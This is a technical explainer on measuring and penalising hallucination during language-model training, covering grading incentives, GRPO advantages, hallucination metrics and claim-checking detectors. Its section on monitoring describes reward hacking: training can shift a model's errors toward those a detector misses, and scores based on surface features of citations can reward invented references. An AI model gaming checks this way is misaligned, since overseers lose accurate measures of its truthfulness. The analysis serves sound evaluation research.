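# Measuring and Penalising Hallucination During the Training of Language Models

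## What hallucination is and how training produces it

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its text is fluent whether or not it is correct. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the relevant evidence. Untrue sentences in a short story requested by a user are not hallucinations, because the model does not present them as fact.

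*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes of hallucination into data, training and inference (generating text after training). Training deserves separate attention because developers can count hallucinations during training and use the count to adjust it.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination, and abstention

An extrinsic hallucination contradicts facts about the world or is not supported by them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

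An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the text the model was given. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is factually correct, so a checker that consults only an encyclopedia would accept it, but it is still an intrinsic hallucination because the task was to report the text.

Researchers define hallucination in different ways. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, defines extrinsic hallucination against the training data, so an answer that has only gone out of date does not count. This definition suits a team that wants to know what its model failed to learn, but it is less useful to a reader who needs the answer to be true today. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

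An abstention is a response in which the model says it does not know instead of answering, for example "I don't know Adam Kalai's birthday." A response to a factual question can therefore be right, wrong or an abstention, and much of what follows depends on how graders treat abstentions.

### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes a typical training sequence: pre-training, two shorter rounds that continue it, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Each stage gives the model a different training signal.

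In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in ordinary text. The loss is cross-entropy, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that no label marks any statement as true or false. Learning a false sentence in the data lowers the loss just as learning a true one does.

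Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a good answer. The loss is again cross-entropy, but computed only on the answer tokens, as in the OLMo 2 training runs of *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). This training signal does not identify wrong answers as wrong, and demonstrations built on facts unfamiliar to the model can eventually make hallucination worse.

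In preference tuning, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt, and a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The training signal is a ranking, and a confident falsehood can rank higher if the raters did not check the facts.

Reinforcement learning uses answers that the current model writes during training. Either a reward model (a network trained to imitate judgements of quality) or a verifier (a program that checks the answer against a known one) scores each answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores therefore reflect the model's current mistakes, whereas demonstrations and preference pairs usually come from a dataset fixed beforehand.

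### Rollouts, advantages and the KL penalty

A rollout is a response that the training program samples from the model in order to score it, and the score is its reward. A reward means little by itself, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simple way round this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The program samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and compares each with the others. The advantage of rollout i is

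A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation by dividing by the size of the group, not by the size minus one, and the figures here do the same. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. A positive value raises the probability of those tokens and a negative value lowers it, with a clip on how far one update can go.

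Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a model's four rollouts for a birthday question include one right answer, two wrong answers and one abstention. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73, while the two wrong answers and the abstention each get −0.58. If all four rollouts had scored 0, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing about truth from the group, however many false dates it contained. An abstention can never have a positive advantage under this grader, because its reward is never above the group's mean.

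*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. If one of the 64 is right under a 0–1 reward, its advantage is +7.94, while each of the others gets −0.13. The correct rollout gets the same advantage whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

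The remaining part of the objective is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For each token *DeepSeekMath* estimates the distance as

q − log q − 1, with q = π_ref / π_θ

where π_ref is the probability of the token under the reference model and π_θ its probability under the current one. If training has doubled a token's probability, q is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. The objective subtracts this, multiplied by a coefficient: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.01 in the OLMo 2 runs. Some later work, *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) among it, drops the term to save memory. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. It does nothing for truth as such. Where the reference model already produces false birthdays, the KL penalty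 holds the new model near them.

### Why guessing pays better than abstaining

Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology, offer the best-known account of how training produces hallucination. Their account covers pre-training and post-training separately.

The pre-training half starts from a yes-or-no question: is this text valid? Any language model can serve as a classifier for that question. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones, and call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Test the classifier on an even mixture of true texts and random draws from E. Then

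error rate of generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration, here the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. Cross-entropy training tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones, even if its training data contained no errors.

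For facts that follow no pattern, the hallucination rate after pre-training should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts overall. This approximation is only suitable for very large corpora, because the full theorem subtracts several corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples, this correction is 0.12, which is more than half of the 20%; with a billion, it is 0.005.

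The bound also does not cover every case. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 always counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", though the word was in the prompt and has only one. It failed because models process text as tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and gets it right. Invented references to publications are harder to explain. They are among the most familiar hallucinations, yet the bound predicts few errors here because most published works appear many times in the data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in *Nature*, suggest that poor internal representation may be the cause.

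None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is not a calibrated model of language. Later training could in principle move a model toward this behaviour, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference tuning and reinforcement learning do reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions. The second half of their paper explains why such training has not eliminated hallucination.

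Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Suppose the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right:

- expected score of guessing: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10
- expected score of abstaining: 0

On a thousand such questions, the guessing model scores about 100 points and makes about 900 false statements, while the abstaining model makes none and scores zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday, which is right one time in 365, scores higher on average than abstaining. Abstaining can come out ahead only when a wrong answer scores less than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit.

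Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how far such scores can mislead.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model but gives nearly three times as many false answers. The *Nature* version adds an experiment in which four frontier models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy falling from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who chose methods by accuracy would have rejected this one, even though it reduced errors.

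Test scores affect the model's weights in two ways. Developers choose data, methods and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) by their benchmark results. More directly, the reinforcement learning reward may itself come from grading answers right or wrong, as in the GRPO set-up that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. The abstention in the birthday example then gets the −0.58.

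The main weakness of the argument is that it shows an incentive to hallucinate but does not show that the incentive causes hallucination. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, called the work entirely theoretical in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. How much of a given model's hallucination comes from the grading is an empirical question, and the closest test so far is inconclusive. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open-weights checkpoints from before and after post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Prompts that asked for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models. However, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate should have been strongest, and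 it was not. Plain instruction-following could account for the rest. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a more radical objection in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that the transformer, the network design behind these models, has no internal representation of what it knows and no mechanism for withholding an answer, so only an external fact-checker, and no reward, can remove hallucination. Their evidence is a checker that blocked every false answer in their tests, which shows that an external check is sufficient but not that it is necessary. They also grant that a model can learn to abstain as a pattern of text and that incentives may make guesses less frequent. Kalai and colleagues, however, cite research in which internal activations predicted factual accuracy. How low the hallucination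 rate can go remains in dispute, but a training team can work on lowering it before that is settled.

Rewarding abstention can also go too far. IBM Think quotes Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, as saying that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either.

### Monitoring and penalising

To monitor or penalise hallucination, a team needs a detector, which is any procedure that labels an answer, claim or passage as hallucinated or not. Monitoring means running the detector on the outputs of successive checkpoints and recording the hallucination rate, without changing the weights. Penalising means using the labels in the training update, for instance by subtracting a point from the reward of every rollout that the detector flags.

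The difference between measuring hallucination and penalising it matters because detectors make mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and raises no false alarms. If 10% of a model's answers are false, the monitor shows 8%, and the team can divide by 0.8 to recover the true figure. Now suppose the team penalises flagged answers during training. Only flagged answers lower the reward, so training can raise the reward by making the model more truthful or by shifting its errors towards the kinds that the detector misses. Say that 7% of answers are still false after training, and the detector now catches only two-sevenths of them. The monitor shows 2%, and dividing by 0.8 gives 2.5%. The model has improved, but by much less than this estimate suggests, because training lowered the catch rate from the 80% that the correction assumes.

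Reward hacking is raising a score in ways that do not serve its purpose, and citations show how easily a poorly designed score can encourage it. Naboulsi trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, without checking that the cited works existed. The model preferred the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations. Such a score would be harmless as a rough description of style, but using it as a reward would reinforce invented references.

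The problem grows as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough once the policy (the model in training) has changed, so it also tests retraining the reward model on new samples during training. It notes that current algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, although even a carefully annotated dataset of reasoning steps had about 20% of its labels wrong.

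Monitoring also carries some risk. A team that keeps the checkpoint with the lowest measured hallucination rate is optimising against the detector, though only weakly, because it chooses among a few dozen candidates, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts every weight. As a precaution, teams usually keep two detectors. The training detector's scores feed the reward, and the team uses a separate evaluation detector only to measure the result.

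## Choosing the metrics

Before building either detector, a team has to decide what to count and what total to divide it by. The decision depends on the kind of answer. A short answer is right or wrong as a whole, a long one contains many separate claims, and an answer drawn from a supplied document has to be supported by that document.

### Short answers

Suppose a model receives N questions, and a grader finds C right answers, W wrong answers and A abstentions. Accuracy is C/N and the abstention rate is A/N. Coverage, the share of questions that the model attempts, is (C + W)/N. Researchers use the name "hallucination rate" for three different quantities:

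- wrong over all questions: W/N
- wrong over attempted questions: W/(C + W)
- wrong over questions not answered correctly: W/(W + A)

W/N is the chance that a user who asks a question gets a false answer. W/(C + W) is the chance that an answer is false when the model gives one. Among the questions the model did not answer correctly, W/(W + A) is the fraction on which it gave a false answer instead of abstaining. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) reports W/N as the hallucination rate and W/(C + W) as "selective risk". The hallucination rate equals selective risk times coverage.

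AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, uses the form that leaves out correct answers. It also has a fourth grade, the partially correct answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, illustrate the grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, where the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. With P partially correct answers, the measures are

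accuracy = C/N

hallucination rate = W/(W + P + A)

Net Score = 100 × (C − W)/N

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in December 2026, keeps these definitions, although the Net Score was originally called the Omniscience Index. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and drops those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Partial answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator, so a model can lower its rate by answering vaguely. The rate also depends on the prompt. Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if confident, and if a team changes such an instruction between checkpoints, the rate will change even if the model has not.

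A single score can combine all three outcomes. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, define

truthfulness = w₁ × C/N + w₂ × A/N − w₃ × W/N

where the weights express how much a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer are worth. Their default weights are 1, 0 and 1, which give correct minus wrong, the same quantity as the Net Score on a smaller scale.

### Two checkpoints compared

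The table applies these measures to two checkpoints tested on the same 1,000 questions. Checkpoint A gets 500 right and 400 wrong, and abstains on 100. Checkpoint B gets 300 right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 400.

| Metric | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 30% | A |
| Wrong over all questions | 40% | 30% | B |
| Wrong over attempted questions | 44.4% | 50% | A |
| Wrong over questions not answered correctly | 80% | 42.9% | B |
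| Correct minus wrong, in points | +10 | 0 | A |

A team could truthfully report either a fall or a rise in hallucination from A to B. B gives 100 fewer wrong answers than A, but also 200 fewer right ones. Whether B is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, A scores 0.5 − 0.4L and B scores 0.3 − 0.3L. The scores are equal at L = 2, and B is better only above that. But at L = 2 both checkpoints score −0.3, and a model that abstained on every question would score 0, so a team that penalises wrong answers this heavily needs a better checkpoint than either.

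The trade-off in this example is realistic. Şenol prompted eleven models to rate their confidence in the information a question required, and to abstain if the average rating fell below 0.9. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, but right answers fell from 86.9% to about 79%. The models lost about two right answers for each wrong one they avoided. The error rate among attempted questions also fell, from 13.1% to 10.3%, so neither hallucination rate would have shown the loss of right answers.

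All of these measures agree when two checkpoints abstain equally often. With A and N fixed, every extra wrong answer replaces a right one, so each measure gets worse as W grows. A team that can adjust how readily a model abstains, for instance with a confidence threshold, can avoid most of the disagreement over denominators by comparing checkpoints at the same abstention rate. Other choices of definition may matter much less than the denominator. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which tested whether models can name the authors of academic papers, scored the errors in three ways that treat invented and omitted names differently. The scores correlated above 0.98 and ranked the academic fields identically.

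### What each score rewards

The weights in the truthfulness score imply a rule for when to answer. If p is the chance that the model's best answer is right, answering beats abstaining when

p > (w₂ + w₃)/(w₁ + w₃)

The default weights put the threshold at 50%. Kalai and colleagues object that a single threshold cannot suit every question, since getting a lift's capacity wrong is worse than expanding an acronym wrongly. They propose stating the penalty in the question itself. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only if it is more than 90% sure. When they added these penalties to SimpleQA questions, the two-answer consistency check raised the scores of all four frontier models. Without it, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

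Any score that gives zero for abstention has a related weakness on hard questions, where zero can be a good result. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. Wei and colleagues report a model that almost always abstained on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. Without access to documents, the version of this model with the best truthfulness score got 1.4% of the questions right and 2.1% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Its score was −0.7, on a scale of −100 to 100.

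One alternative is the F-score that *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) adapts from SimpleQA, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions:

F = 2C/(2C + 2W + A)

A model that always abstains now scores zero. Checkpoint A scores 0.53 and checkpoint B 0.38. However, guessing can still raise the score. Replacing an abstention with a guess that has probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F whenever p is above F/2. This threshold is lower for weaker models, so they can gain from worse guesses. Checkpoint A would gain from any guess with more than a 26% chance of being right, and B from any above 19%.

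The hallucination rate that leaves out correct answers can rise during training even when the model makes no new false statements, because its denominator shrinks as the model learns. Suppose that by checkpoint B the model has learned the answers to 200 of the 400 questions on which it used to abstain, and nothing else has changed. It now has 500 right answers, 300 wrong answers and 200 abstentions. The rate rises from 42.9% to 60%, while wrong answers stay at 30% of all questions and fall from 50% to 37.5% of attempted questions. The rate is useful for studying how a model handles the limits of its knowledge, but a team should not use it alone to follow a run in which accuracy is also changing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses it alongside accuracy, giving accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's overall index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight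 of 5%.

### Counting the answers correctly

These formulas depend on the grades being correct. An exact-match grader will mark a valid answer wrong if the list of accepted answers omits it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore warns that failing an exact match does not establish a hallucination. Abstentions can also be misgraded. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in healthcare agents, recognises refusals by searching for common phrases. If a model learned to decline using different phrases, this method would count its abstentions as hallucinations.

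Some abstentions are also mistakes, because the model could have answered correctly. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) points out that counting these directly would take an oracle that could tell which questions the model can answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) avoids this problem with its False Abstention Cost measure, which counts how often a model abstains under one prompt on questions it answers correctly under a baseline prompt. A training team can do the same using the starting checkpoint as the baseline. If the starting checkpoint answers 500 questions correctly and a later checkpoint abstains on 180 of them, the unnecessary abstention rate is 36%. Some of the starting checkpoint's correct answers will be lucky guesses, so it is safer to ask it each question several times and keep only those it consistently gets right.

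### Long answers

A biography or an explanation may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so one grade for the whole answer loses most of the information. The usual method is to split the answer into claims and check each against evidence. If S claims are supported and U are not, then

factual precision = S/(S + U)

detail level = S

The hallucination rate over checkable claims is one minus factual precision. It also depends on whether the average is taken over responses or over claims. If one answer makes a single claim, which is supported, and another makes 50, of which 40 are supported, the average of the two precisions is 90%, but only 41 of the 51 claims, or 80%, are supported. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over responses, so a one-line answer counts as much as a page-long one.

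Using precision alone rewards a model for saying little. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with 50, and is far easier to produce. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being right, a one-claim answer would be perfect 95% of the time and a 50-claim answer only 8% of the time. A model can also raise its precision by leaving out the claims it is least sure of. Developers sometimes want this, but precision does not measure how much useful information is lost along with the errors.

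Detail level measures this loss better than length does, because false claims also make an answer longer. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, however, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Precision and detail level were both high, but the answer was of little use, so a third measure has to check that the answer is relevant to the question.

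Recall complements precision by measuring what share of the facts that should be in an answer appear there. It is hard to compute for an open question such as "Who was Marie Curie?", because nobody can list all the facts that belong in a good answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a reference list from documents retrieved for the question, which makes recall computable but dependent on which documents the search returns. Matching the answer to the list is also difficult. *LongRecall* (2025) points out that several claims may together establish one reference fact, so in principle every combination of claims is a candidate, and an answer with 20 claims has more than a million combinations.

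A common compromise is to choose a number K of supported claims that would make an answer detailed enough. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives the formulas:

recall@K = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

If no claim is supported, F1@K is zero. Suppose one answer makes 5 claims, all supported, and another makes 24, of which 18 are supported. With K = 20, the short answer scores 0.40 and the long one 0.82. With K = 5, the short answer scores 1 and the long one 0.86. K therefore determines how many errors are acceptable in exchange for more detail, much as the weights do for short answers, and a team should fix it before looking at any results. Recall@K also counts supported claims without distinguishing important facts from trivial ones.

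### Answers from supplied documents

For a summary, or an answer based on retrieved passages, the evidence is the supplied text:

groundedness rate = claims supported by the supplied text / all checkable claims in the response

Groundedness has the same form as factual precision, but world knowledge does not count as support, so the true founding date in the Google example is ungrounded. An answer that repeats an error in the document is fully grounded but still false, so a team whose documents may be wrong also needs to measure factual precision.

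Many responses can be flawed even when a high percentage of claims are grounded. If 98% of claims are grounded and errors are independent, 18% of ten-claim summaries contain at least one ungrounded claim. For legal or medical work, the share of responses with no serious ungrounded claim may be the more useful metric. Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark of legal tasks gives no credit to work with a material hallucination against the source documents, even if the work meets every other criterion.

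Recall is easier to define here because the source is finite. If a user supplies a list of facts that the answer must include, K is the length of that list. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) used a complete record of motor races to check both what models wrote about them and what they left out. Ranking the models by precision gave a different order from ranking them by F1. When the prompt told five models to state every fact that the data supported, average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47 and only two of the models improved, so a team cannot assume that a longer answer covers more of the source.

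Some test questions should come with text that is misleading or lacks the answer. For these, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* measures how often the model answers when it should abstain. With misleading text, even a true answer counts as a failure, because the test measures whether the model detects unreliable text. A response such as "the document does not give a date" may contain no checkable claim, which leaves its groundedness rate undefined. Such responses should count as abstentions and not enter the average as 0% or 100%.

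### Calibration error and the Brier score

A hallucination rate counts a wrong answer given with 55% confidence the same as one given with 99% confidence. If the model states a probability with each answer, a team can also measure calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

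To compute expected calibration error, sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, and in each bin take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. With n_b answers in bin b and n in total,

calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

The Brier score avoids bins. If p_i is the stated probability for answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

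Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. The three models below each answer ten questions and get six right, so all three have a hallucination rate of 40%.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten answers | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on six (five right), 20% on four (one right) | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The model that always states 90% is overconfident, and both measures show it. The model that always states 60% has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The last model is slightly less well calibrated but much more useful. If it abstained on the four answers with 20% confidence, it would keep five of its six right answers and make one error instead of four.

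The Brier score captures this difference because it has three parts. When every answer in a bin has the same stated confidence, the score equals a calibration term, minus a term for how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the last model these are 0.004, 0.082 and 0.24, which give 0.162. A model minimises its expected Brier score by stating its true probability of being right, so the score is also a candidate for a training reward.

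Calibration error can also understate miscalibration, because a wide bin can mix overconfident and underconfident answers whose gaps cancel. Neither calibration error nor the Brier score can replace a hallucination rate. A model that is wrong 90% of the time and always states 10% confidence has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.09, better than any model in the table.

Stated probabilities also need testing before anyone builds a rule on them. In Şenol's experiment, raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 only reduced coverage from 94.5% to 93.7%, while raising it to 0.9 reduced coverage to 87.6%. Most of the models' ratings were evidently near the top of the scale, so a threshold of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance of being right. In addition, a checkpoint that abstains more is scored on fewer and probably easier questions. A separate test that requires a best guess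 and a probability for every question keeps the comparison between checkpoints fair.

### A recommended set

Before training starts, a team should choose one main measure and set limits for its guardrail metrics, which track what a penalty must not damage. One such limit is a maximum acceptable fall in accuracy. The team should also save the raw counts for each checkpoint so that it can calculate any of the other rates above later if needed.

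| Task | Main measure | Report beside it | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Wrong over all questions | Wrong over attempted questions; truthfulness score with fixed weights; Brier score if the model states confidence | Accuracy; abstention on questions the starting checkpoint got right |
| Long answers | Factual precision | F1@K with K fixed in advance | Detail level; relevance and helpfulness compared with the starting checkpoint |
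| Answers from supplied documents | Groundedness rate | Share of responses with no serious ungrounded claim; answers given when the text supports none | Coverage of the important facts in the source; abstention on answerable questions |

To measure relevance and helpfulness, Chen and colleagues had a language model compare each answer from the trained model with one from the same model before training. A win rate below 50% for the trained model would indicate that training had made its answers worse overall. Every run also needs a fixed test of skills unrelated to factual recall, such as coding and mathematics, because the updates that reduce hallucination change the same weights the model uses to write code.

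## Building a detector that reads the model's output

All these metrics need labels, which a detector has to supply. The detectors described here read only text: the model's answer and, in most designs, evidence to compare it with. Others read the model's internal activations. Two rates describe any detector's performance. The hit rate is the share of hallucinated items it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags.

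### Comparing an answer with a reference

The simplest case is a short question with a known answer. A second language model, called a judge, receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and outputs a grade of right, wrong or abstained. A judge can accept "the fourteenth of March" where the reference has "14 March", which an exact-match grader would reject. Each answer requires one call to the judge.

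Judges are good at this task. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) compared an open-weights judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with human annotators on open-ended questions. The judge agreed with the annotators on 95.8% of individual judgements, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93.7%. But the annotators saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised both figures.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini as a judge on human-labelled answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The judge missed 0.46% of the wrong answers but marked 8.5% of the right ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased. A training penalty based on this judge would discourage hedging even when the answer was correct.

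A reference answer covers only one point, so the judge will usually pass a response that gives the right date but adds a false detail. Long answers rarely have a reference, and Chen and colleagues argue that a judge working from memory cannot replace one, because even the best models hallucinate when they assess long responses.

### Splitting a response into claims

Checking long answers claim by claim goes back to FActScore (2023), which split biographies into short "atomic" facts and compared each with Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) extended the method to other topics and searched Google instead of Wikipedia. It also added steps to rewrite vague claims and remove irrelevant ones.

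Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that FActScore and SAFE both extract opinions and figures of speech as claims, so a model can lose points for them. SAFE also turned one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place." FActScore left pronouns unresolved, and a claim that begins with "His" makes a poor search query.

Their own detector, VeriScore, works in three steps:

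1. A language model goes through the response sentence by sentence, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context. It lists the verifiable claims, each a single event or state with the dates, places and other details needed to identify it. It skips opinions, advice and fiction.
2. A program sends each claim to Google as a query and keeps the titles, links and snippets of up to ten results.
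3. A language model labels each claim as supported or unsupported by those results.

The two counts give factual precision and F1@K. In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims only 26 times. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

VeriScore can locate individual errors in a long answer. Its main weakness is that "unsupported" often means only that the search was inconclusive. Annotators who checked 320 claims against their search results found that the results supported 55%, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. It may well be true, but no search snippet mentioned both the tigers and the era. VeriScore's hallucination rate therefore counts some obscure truths as hallucinations,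 and a model could lower its rate by preferring facts that are easy to find online.

A third label for insufficient evidence helps only if the judge applies it correctly. In *LLMpedia* (2026), human experts and the judge disagreed most about "refuted" claims, because the judge sometimes treated evidence that did not mention a claim as evidence against it. The researchers added a rule to the prompt distinguishing evidence that omits a claim from evidence that contradicts it. They also used a program to change "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

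### Making claim checking fast enough for training

VeriScore in its original form was too slow for reinforcement learning. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average response, with 14 sentences and 23 claims, needed 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to verify them, which took about 100 seconds in total. At this speed, checking 512 rollouts one after another would take about 14 hours. VeriScore is also expensive to run with a commercial model. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 responses, or about $2.60 each, before they trained open models to do the same job.

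Chen and colleagues reduced the time from about 2 minutes to under 5 seconds per response, mostly by running the steps in parallel. Their program sends the extraction requests for all sentences in one batch and the verification requests in another. It also issues the Google searches without waiting for each to return. A pool of servers running Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct handles the requests. Parallelism reduces the waiting time but not the number of model calls or searches, so a team still has to pay for the searches and the extra GPUs.

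They used the fast version only in training and kept the original VeriScore for the final evaluation, partly to show that the model had not overfitted to one judge. This check is weaker than using two independent detectors, because both versions extract claims and search Google in the same way. A misleading snippet may therefore cause both to accept the same false claim.

To reduce the work, Rajendhran and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on VeriScore's outputs to extract and label all the claims in a single pass. The program runs one search for each sentence of the response instead of each claim, then gives the model the response and all the search snippets together, about 4,000 tokens of evidence. The average times they list fall from 104 seconds to 23, a 4.5-fold speed-up, but they report an overall speed-up of 6.6 times.

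This faster detector's scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single responses and 0.94 for whole models, so it is better at ranking models than at scoring one rollout. Of the claims that VeriScore extracted, it gave 66% the same label and 17.6% a different one, and it missed 15%. It was trained on VeriScore's labels, so it may have inherited VeriScore's errors. Rajendhran and colleagues consider it less suited to training that needs immediate feedback, because it still has to write out every claim.

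### Checking the whole response at once

The detector in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) checks the response for contradictions with a set of retrieved documents, without using a list of claims. It outputs 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds at least one.

Before training begins, a program searches Google for each training prompt, using an existing answer to that prompt, and saves up to ten web pages. The researchers discard prompts with fewer than three usable pages. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages, of up to 512 tokens each, from the saved pages. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, then reads the prompt, the response and the passages in one pass. With four copies of the judge on eight H100 GPUs, this method had 2 to 4 times the throughput of a VeriScore reward, depending on response length.

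The check catches statements that the documents contradict, but it passes invented details that the documents don't mention. VeriScore would flag both. In Song and colleagues' sample of 320 claims, VeriScore's rule would flag the 144 claims that were contradicted or inconclusive. A contradiction rule applied to the same search snippets would flag only 16: the 9 contradicted claims and 7 inconclusive ones that some search results supported and others contradicted. Full web pages should reveal more contradictions than snippets do, but a team that switches rules should still expect a very different hallucination rate from the same model.

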